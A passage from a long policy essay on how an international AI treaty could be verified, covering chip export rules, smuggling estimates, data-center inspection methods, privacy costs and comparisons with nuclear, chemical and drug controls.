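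The approval rule is a more serious weakness. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection in its own country. Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority of the council, which would remove this veto if the council had at least three members. Under either version, a refusal would be some evidence of a violation, because a country that was complying would usually gain by letting the inspectors in. It might still refuse if the site held military secrets.

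### What American law already requires

The official text of the January 2026 chip rules is narrower than Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies only to exports to China and Macau, and only to chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than its newest products. It also loosened the law. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse to license these exports, and they now consider each application if the exporter meets certain conditions:

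- The buyer must check the identity of anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- A company that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them, meaning the numbers that make up the finished model, to anyone not named in the license unless the bureau agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.
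- The exporter must describe the physical security at the site.
- China may receive no more than half as much computing power, from any one type of chip, as American customers have.

Alexander is right that American officials already routinely ask for identity checks, laboratory tests and security plans. The bureau expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year. But the rule does not apply when a company in Texas buys chips for its own use, and a treaty's rules would. The rule also does not create a registry, because buyers do not have to keep reporting where the chips are. It has covered very few chips so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government began to allow the sales.

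Identity checks on cloud customers in general are weaker still. A Chinese company can usually rent restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia without breaking American law, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

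Congress is also considering whether to make exporters prove where their chips are. The Chip Security Act would let officials choose among several methods, including site visits, statements from companies and pings. In a ping, a server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without copying the secret key that identifies it. Pings don't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected, but a chip that stops replying would be a reason to visit.

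The chip industry's trade association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March describes site audits only as "periodic", as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If owners can guess when the auditors are coming, they can move the evidence first, a weakness the MIRI draft avoids. Officials would also have up to a year to begin requiring any of the methods. In November, the bill was one of three that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.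 On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. It still needed House approval. Informants would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines the government collected, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). Rewards could be very large, since billions of dollars' worth of chips are involved. Scher and colleagues also rely heavily on whistleblowers and would offer them asylum, but they left rewards out of their treaty because they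 worried that governments might see rewards as payment for betraying one's country.

### How well the United States has tracked its chips

No government has tried to find all of the world's AI chips, but the United States has been trying since 2022 to keep the best ones out of China. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers still moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

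Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the highest figures, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. These estimates use different units and periods, and Epoch AI says that its range overlaps with the earlier ones. All of them are inferred rather than counted. CNAS, for example, extrapolated from known smuggling cases.

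The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to check even one buyer. As Grunewald recounts, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

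The audit was obviously flawed, whatever happened to the other 50,000 chips, because the company that had sold them conducted it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new export rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal that followed. Two weeks later Nvidia expanded its own export-control programs, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

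Some of the warning signs were in ordinary records. One firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An official who compared the two figures would have had good reason to ask where the servers were going. Grunewald sees the same pattern in most of the alleged cases, with a little-known company ordering and receiving far more chips than its business could use.

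Customs records can also expose smuggling. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers probably lied to Malaysian customs and told the truth to Chinese customs, who had no reason to stop them. If China had signed a treaty, smugglers would have to lie to both, and the two countries' figures might then agree.

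Investigators who rely on public records will also miss many diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for such chips and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low, because it included only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

Smuggling on this scale is a problem for any plan that starts from sales records. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of everything chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. But many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centers that satellites could spot and the Chinese government could inspect at any time.

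The Chinese government has had no reason to search for smuggled chips, because the export controls exist to hold China back. A treaty that also restrained the United States would give China something in return for searching. That would help most with chips in private hands. If the Chinese government were hiding chips itself, foreign inspectors would have to look for them without honest local help, as American investigators have had to do with smuggled chips. China would face the same problem if the American government hid chips, but American companies own far more of them, so a secret project would need a much smaller share.

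## What would inspectors do in a data center, and what would they see?

A government that has found a data center still doesn't know what the chips there are doing. The owner of a site with 10,000 H100s might declare that the site only runs finished models for customers, but those chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Inspectors would therefore need some way to check the owner's claim.

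The MIRI draft would make owners accept "continuous on-site verification" and lists several ways of doing it. Two groups have studied these methods in more detail: Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of them at the think tank RAND, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. At the example site, the main steps would be:

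| Step | What it can show | What else inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and seals | The declared chips are there, and nobody has opened the servers | How many chips the company has, and of what kind |
| Cameras | Nobody has moved chips or tampered with equipment | The building's layout and the movements of staff |
| Power measurements | How hard the chips are working, and whether they follow the rhythm of training | How busy the company's services are |
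| Network measurements | Whether the chips exchange as much data as training needs | Very little from the amount of data, but a great deal from its contents |
| Declarations of work | Nothing alone, but inspectors get claims to test | The company's projects, and possibly its code and data |
| Re-running a sample of work | The declared work really produced the declared results | The models, code and data in the sample |
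| Resident inspectors | Chips that should be off stay off | Whatever they see and hear at the site |

### Counting and watching the chips

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips with the registry. They would also look for rooms, power cables and generators missing from the building's plans. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 standard servers. Inspectors could count the servers in a day or two, but opening every one would take much longer, so they would probably open a random sample. Suppose the owner had put fake chips in 5 percent of the servers and taken the real ones elsewhere. A sample of 60 servers would include at least one of these servers about 95 percent of the time. Sampling is much less likely to catch a small theft. If the owner had done this to only three servers, which is enough to break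 the draft's 16-chip limit, inspectors who opened a tenth of the servers would miss all three nearly three-quarters of the time.

An inventory stays accurate only if the hardware doesn't change afterward. Inspectors could use seals to tell whether anyone had opened a server, and cameras to tell whether anyone had carried one out. Most data centers already have security cameras. Inspectors could review the recordings at the site, so no live video would have to leave the building.

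Resident inspectors would look after the seals and meters and watch repairs. They would also enforce one of the draft's strictest rules, under which the owner must switch off a set of chips if the available methods can't give enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors would then have to keep checking that the chips are off.

These steps reveal what hardware a company has, which Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than its models and methods. Competitors would still like to know how many chips the company has, but nobody can read a customer's files from outside a sealed server.

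### Telling training from inference

During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second. Thousands of chips each process some examples and calculate how the model should change, then exchange their results, update the model and start again. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, these changes in power use happen across the whole cluster at once. Inference doesn't have this regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them.

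In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this rhythm. (Baker is also the lead author of the RAND paper.) They simulated data centers used mainly for training and others used mainly for inference. The rhythm of a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links get congested, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They instead used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a signal as its frequency changes.

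When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five-minute recordings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference recordings as training. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp one onto an existing cable.

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site that did only inference would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Inspectors would therefore have to wait for repeated alarms before acting. Over a full day, with the false-alarm rate lowered to 0.1 percent, the method caught at least 87 percent of training runs that used the strongest disguise the researchers found. That disguise also made small-scale training need roughly two to four times as much compute.

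The researchers had no recordings from a real data center. The training runs they tried to detect used at least 90 percent of the simulated site's peak AI power, so the 96 percent figure does not apply to a small run alongside a lot of inference. At the example site, a run using only a tenth of the chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Other kinds of computing could also set off the meter, because it detects any regular cycle.

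Measuring each chip separately would help with small runs. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Measuring every chip this way would need far more equipment, which inspectors would have to install inside the servers. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from a real Nvidia H200 and include training hidden within declared inference. They are better evidence of how one chip behaves than a simulation would be, but they can't show how thousands of chips behave together.

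Measuring a data center's power use would reveal little private information. A meter on the building's supply would not let inspectors read anyone's conversations, though its readings might help a competitor guess how many customers the company has.

A harder problem is that training and inference are becoming more alike. In some kinds of training, a model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to grade, and writing answers is inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the line between the two may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because finished models can now do more when given more compute. Inspectors could then correctly classify every chip as used for training or inference and still miss a dangerous gain in ability.

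### Why slower connections help

The draft also lets inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, which could make training impractical, so inspectors would depend less on detecting it.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) and each takes two bytes, for a total of 140 gigabytes. In ordinary training, servers holding copies of the model have to exchange roughly that much data at every step. Over a fast data-center connection, at about 100 gigabytes a second, the exchange would take under two seconds. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft treats separate servers as one cluster, it would take about 45 seconds. If the calculations in each step took one second, the chips would then be idle 98 percent of the time.

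Inference on the same model needs much less communication between servers. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model and answer questions on its own. Questions and answers are usually a few kilobytes each, so slow cables between servers would hardly affect inference.

The limit would also protect privacy, because inspectors would only have to check the cables and switches, not the data passing through them. But models too large for one server also need fast connections for inference. A treaty could allow fast connections within small groups of chips and slow ones between groups, although the groups would have to grow as models do. Scher and colleagues base the idea on 2025 training methods, and methods that exchange data less often would make the limit less effective.

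### Checking the declared work

The draft allows some training, so inspectors would sometimes have to find out what kind was taking place. The company would declare each job, including its model, code, data and required compute. Inspectors would then check that the declared jobs had happened and that they accounted for everything the chips had done.

To check a training run, inspectors would pick at random two consecutive copies of the model that the company had saved during training, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result closely matched the later copy. To check inference, they would put a random sample of users' questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If 1 percent of the recorded answers were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, even if the company had answered billions of questions.

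But computers don't always give the same answer twice. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and tiny rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could reproduce inference exactly if companies recorded their random choices and which requests they processed together, and used whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, though in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. A company might also invent a convincing record of work it never did. The paper lists many extra tests for this but leaves open which would be enough.

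Even if every declared job is genuine, the company may have run others that it didn't declare. Inspectors would compare the work declared with the work the chips could have done. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs should have taken only 6 million, the company would have to explain the other 1.2 million. The chips might have been idle, or the company's software might have been slow. Chips can run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job, so inspectors would need a good estimate of what was normal for each one. They could also question declarations that seemed implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

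Small errors in this accounting matter a lot under the MIRI draft. If inspectors could not account for 5 percent of the work at the example site, the missing work would equal 500 chips running full time. Those chips could reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold in under six hours and 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days.

Baker and colleagues wanted to detect much larger violations, involving thousands of AI chips running for several months. They say methods that observe chips from outside work best where a small undeclared share would not be a major concern. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit. Their fairly hopeful conclusions therefore support a treaty aimed at the very largest projects, but not necessarily the MIRI draft.

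Devices called network taps could reduce the error by recording what the chips send one another. A single fast connection can fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Nobody yet knows how to reliably confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. If the traffic were encrypted, the company would also have to share the keys. A company might one day be able to prove what it had run while revealing much less to inspectors, by using security features inside the chips or cryptographic fingerprints of a site's traffic like those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

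### Conversations and customers' files

Inspectors can't re-run a chatbot's answer without the user's question, so somebody has to keep the question. That would conflict with the zero data retention that some AI companies already offer. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the conflict:

- Companies could delete the records after a few days.
- Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request.
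- Customers with little data could be exempt.
- Inspectors could choose exchanges at random from a list of codes that don't reveal the contents, and the company would store only those.

Storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model, so the real cost is to privacy.

Privacy would depend largely on whether people read the stored conversations. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the work on a "trusted cluster" of computers that inspectors would supply and operate. The company would control the room around the computers, so it could block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information left, ideally to a single verdict of pass or fail. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data center, built jointly by the governments in a treaty, where none of them could see the others' data. Under either plan, inspectors could confirm that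 a model had answered a medical question without learning who asked it or why.

If test results were unclear, Baker and colleagues would let the tests release more information and, in serious cases, let inspectors read a company's code directly. A company under suspicion could lose some of its confidentiality before anyone had shown that it had broken a rule.

### What the MIRI draft lets inspectors read

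Under the draft treaty, a developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit all of the code and data. Staff of the treaty's inspecting agency get supervised access to everything, and the agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. Two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. The agency can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities.

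Many organizations would never reach this level. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Further training of an existing 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10^22 FLOP after about 24 billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 books. A clinic or law firm that adapted a model to its own files would probably use far less. A national health service, a large bank or a social media company might use more, and foreign officials could then read its patients' records or customers' messages.

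Scher and colleagues were aware of this danger, and their notes mention health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified information. They included these safeguards:

- The agency must log who looks at the data, in a way that suits its sensitivity.
- There must be protections against copying and unauthorized disclosure.
- Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.
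- Sites that matter for national security may have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

The ban on removing data has a large gap, because private records or trade secrets could leave the building inside the model. Models can memorize parts of their training data, and Baker and colleagues suggest testing for this to confirm what a company trained a model on. The developer must give the agency copies of the model on request, including the finished one, and the agency must share information about training runs with the United States and China.

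Access logs would help to catch an inspector who looked through records without a good reason. They would do much less to protect a company whose main secret is a clever training method, because an inspector who had a good reason to review the code could remember the method and describe it to others.

The lighter rules would mostly help governments. A military data center could ask for fewer foreign visitors, but the draft gives hospitals and newspapers no similar right. A footnote recommends keeping "sensitive user data" away from inspectors and limiting the methods "when possible", but the footnote is in the commentary, not the treaty.

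The rules on training and on chip use also don't limit what a government may do with information its inspectors obtained properly. An inspector might come across evidence of tax evasion, or the name of a dissident's doctor. The ban on unauthorized disclosure would not settle whether the inspector's government could authorize officials to use that information. A rule that officials may use what they see only to enforce the treaty would close much of this gap without depriving inspectors of anything they need for their work.

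### How soon could inspections start?

Estimates of when all this could work differ because they cover different methods. Scher and colleagues think inspections could begin with 2025 technology, because people would be on site and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Citing a 2024 estimate, they allow two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring devices that would hold up against a government willing to cheat but afraid of getting caught. They think fitting these devices to existing chips could take another one or two years.

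Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that training methods may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They think the devices that sit outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to do this everywhere.

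Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could each provide separate evidence of cheating: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The last three could start fairly soon because they need little new technology. They would also make the others harder to defeat, since a company would need employees' help to fool the meters. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a company would have many people to keep quiet, though AI may reduce the number it needs. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and they give no date for that.

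Scher and colleagues can start so early because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that a running chip is following the rules. A treaty signed tomorrow could be strict if governments were willing to shut down many ordinary AI services. If they wanted to keep those services running, they would have to accept much more uncertainty about compliance for several years.

The five-year estimate also depends on somebody doing the work. According to Baker and colleagues, most of the technical problems they identified were getting little or no work in early 2025. The main grants they found were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, and some of the later money was for purposes other than verification. If a serious program had begun when Harack and colleagues published their report, it would have finished in mid-2030, the year in which Plan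 A predicts superintelligence if nobody delays it.

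## Are nuclear, chemical and drug controls a fair comparison?

Governments already send inspectors into nuclear plants, missile factories, slaughterhouses and pharmacies. Supporters of an AI treaty cite these programs as evidence that inspectors can control a dangerous technology without watching the public. Most of the programs don't monitor the public. But they have failed in ways that an AI treaty might too, and AI chips have far more uses than uranium or Xanax.

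### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries aren't secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 lists 1,388 facilities and other locations under these safeguards. Inspectors carried out 3,155 checks that year, spent 14,777 days in the field, and had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015) gives a lower figure of around 700 facilities, which counts only those that inspectors visited in a year.

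Nuclear safeguards are cheap. The IAEA had 848 safeguards staff in 2023 and a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on data centers. Safeguards also barely affect anyone outside the nuclear industry, because the cameras monitor fuel and equipment and nobody checks how people use the electricity.

An AI treaty might have to cover about as many sites as the IAEA does if it applied to every data center above 10,000 H100-equivalents. But it would need much more time at each one. IAEA inspectors spend an average of less than 11 days a year per location, whereas the MIRI draft calls for ongoing access to the chips. Keeping two inspectors at each of 1,388 sites all year would take about a million days of work, nearly 70 times what the IAEA does now.

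The IAEA also aims to be more precise than Plan A. In 2024 it was safeguarding 240,530 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of even one. Plan A expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the IAEA could account for only that share of its material, about 3,600 bombs' worth would be unaccounted for. Most of the material is plutonium inside used reactor fuel, which is hard to extract. A single missing chip is harmless, so chip inspectors can tolerate more error, though the MIRI draft would allow them less than Plan A would.

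Iraq is the best-known failure. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research center and found the declared uranium where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same center. The IAEA learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. They can get in within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, and they made 149 such visits in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. By the end of 2024, 143 countries had accepted the protocol, but the IAEA concluded for only 75 countries that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 92, it concluded this only about the material they had declared. The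 IAEA did not detect a suspected reactor in Syria until after Israel bombed the building in 2007. It now thinks the building was very likely a nuclear reactor.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors caught it. In 1992 their samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, expelled them in 2002, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had no access to the country in 2024. Other governments had evidence of cheating but could not agree on an effective response, so better measurements would not have changed much.

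Iran's case is unresolved. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By March 2026, the IAEA (2026) had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium and could not rule out that some of it had gone to weapons. By then, another war had stopped all inspections. Inspectors returned to one power plant in June, according to a later IAEA statement (2026), but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's director was still asking to see the main sites in October.

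The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let countries go beyond sanctions and use "other means at their disposal" to stop a forbidden AI project. If those means included air strikes, inspectors could lose track of chips they had been monitoring.

### Missile factories and chemical plants

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. They were checking for the SS-20, which the United States and the Soviet Union had banned in a 1987 treaty. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The inspections affected the factories' workers and drivers but hardly anyone else. They covered only those two gates, and the right to keep inspectors there ended in 2001. The treaty collapsed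 in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a different banned missile, built at another factory.

New START, a later treaty between the two countries, allowed each side 18 inspections a year of the other's long-range nuclear forces. When inspectors chose a missile to check, its crew covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Eighteen visits were enough because the two governments also exchanged detailed lists of their weapons and could see each other's missile silos by satellite. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

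Science alone can't determine how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The talks failed to ban all tests, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground explosions, which would have required inspectors to check. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year is the same kind of judgment.

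The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers more ordinary businesses. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. Factories that make or use more than a set amount of the ingredients must declare it and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but nobody monitors people who buy pens containing the ink. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors.

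Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. The chlorine attacks are the more worrying precedent for AI. Syria used chlorine despite the convention's ban on using it as a weapon. The convention has no other control on chlorine, and doesn't try to track the supply, because so many people need it to treat water and make plastics.

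Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, but none did, and no member has ever demanded one anywhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say governments tend not to accuse a country that has a powerful ally, as Syria did in Russia. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would improve on the MIRI draft, under which China or the United States could block an inspection.

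An AI inspectorate would also be harder to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Chemical inspectors' procedures have barely changed since 1997, but AI inspectors might have to revise theirs every year or two. Counting chips wouldn't require a highly paid expert, but one would probably be needed to check that a company's training code uses only approved methods, as the MIRI draft requires.

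### Inspectors in American industry

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, retells a story he couldn't trace about a Washington insider dealing with Silicon Valley. Whenever the insider suggested an obvious rule, the technology people protested that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The insider then had to explain that officials had regulated eggs or milk, or something similar, the same way for fifty years.

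Some American industries accept permanent on-site inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, where they can go almost anywhere and look at almost any record. People in the nearest town have no dealings with them. But on-site inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

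Meat inspection is even more thorough. Federal inspectors examine cattle and pigs before and after slaughter, and a company that sells meat across state lines can't slaughter them without an inspector present. The law exempts people who slaughter their own animals to eat at home, and the government doesn't record who buys meat. The system failed in 1993, when hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. Inspectors had relied on sight, touch and smell, which can't detect the bacteria. AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they looked only for large training runs and a company found a way to improve its models without one.

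The government can shut down a slaughterhouse that locks out these domestic inspectors, but no one has comparable power over the United States or China if either locks out treaty inspectors.

### Controlled medicines

Alexander compares regulating AI chips to regulating potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He observes that a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 despite the rules, but admits that the rules are a great nuisance. Doctors fill out extra forms and argue with pharmacists, patients miss doses when something goes wrong with a prescription, and severe shortages occasionally occur. He still thinks the rules didn't affect most people who weren't running Xanax factories, and that AI chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

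The comparison is weaker on privacy than he allows, because prescription tracking is much closer to mass surveillance than a factory audit is. As he mentions, pharmacies must record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search. These databases cover tens of millions of Americans, most of whom are not suspected of anything, and a prescription can show that somebody has anxiety or attention deficit disorder. Police in many states can also get the records, under varying rules.

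A chip registry would be less intrusive than the prescription database because it would list few individuals. An H100 costs about $40,000, by Alexander's figure, and nearly all the owners are companies. The closest equivalent to the prescription database would be a list of everyone who rents computing power, or a record of what they asked an AI to do. Whether a treaty would need either matters far more to the public than what it requires of factories.

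The drug rules also failed at the level of companies and shipments, where Alexander's comparison is strongest. American drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years. Officials had records of the deliveries in a federal database but did not stop the shipments in time. A chip registry would likewise be useful only if somebody acted on suspicious orders, such as those from the server buyer in Bangkok.

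An AI treaty could involve both this kind of paperwork and the policing that Alexander associates with the ban on cocaine. Officials could regulate large data centers much as they regulate drug factories. But to find the smallest clusters, the MIRI draft includes methods that police also use to find cocaine, such as sting operations. These methods would affect far fewer people than drug policing does, since few people could afford even 16 H100s. Alexander's comparison therefore supports Plan A better than it supports the MIRI draft.

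### Why AI chips are not like uranium

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues against the nuclear comparison. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, and a government can control it without knowing about the countless uses of electricity. AI chips themselves have countless uses, so the essay concludes that controlling them as tightly as some people propose would require "a large intrusion into the privacy and freedoms of all people and industries".

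The writer claims expertise in the computing that AI requires and a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The essay says the writer searched for many months for a way to identify only the excessively risky uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, and eventually decided there was probably no such method. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who in 2023 proposed having chips keep records that inspectors could use to check for large training runs, had hoped for a similar method.

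The essay accepts some export controls on chips and identity checks on customers. Its larger concern is that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, especially while democracies are weakening. The writer thinks this danger is probably greater than the one strict controls are meant to prevent.

Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips because power-plant uranium differs physically from bomb uranium. Most power plants use uranium in which about 3 to 5 percent of the atoms are the type that splits easily, while a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Inspectors can measure the difference and look for the rows of centrifuges a country would need to get from one level to the other. But an H100 chip that has just completed a forbidden training run is identical to one that has been answering users' questions.

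Nuclear work also leaves traces. The IAEA found particles of processed uranium at two places in Iran that the government had never declared, and was still asking about them at the end of 2024. Chips leave no such residue. Once a company has erased its records and hidden the finished model, an inspector who arrives a month later may find nothing wrong. AI inspectors therefore have to watch chips while they are running, when other people's data is passing through them.

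### Do the replies answer the objection?

Supporters reply that a treaty would cover only specialized chips. This is a good answer to the claim that controls would intrude on everyone's computers, since even the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit is far above anything in a laptop. It is a weaker answer to concerns about privacy, because people who don't own these chips still depend on them. A hospital that rents computing power and a student who asks a chatbot for help both use machines that inspectors would check.

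They also point out that owners would keep their chips. Most owners would under both plans, just as power companies keep their uranium, but owners would lose some control over where their chips were and when they could run.

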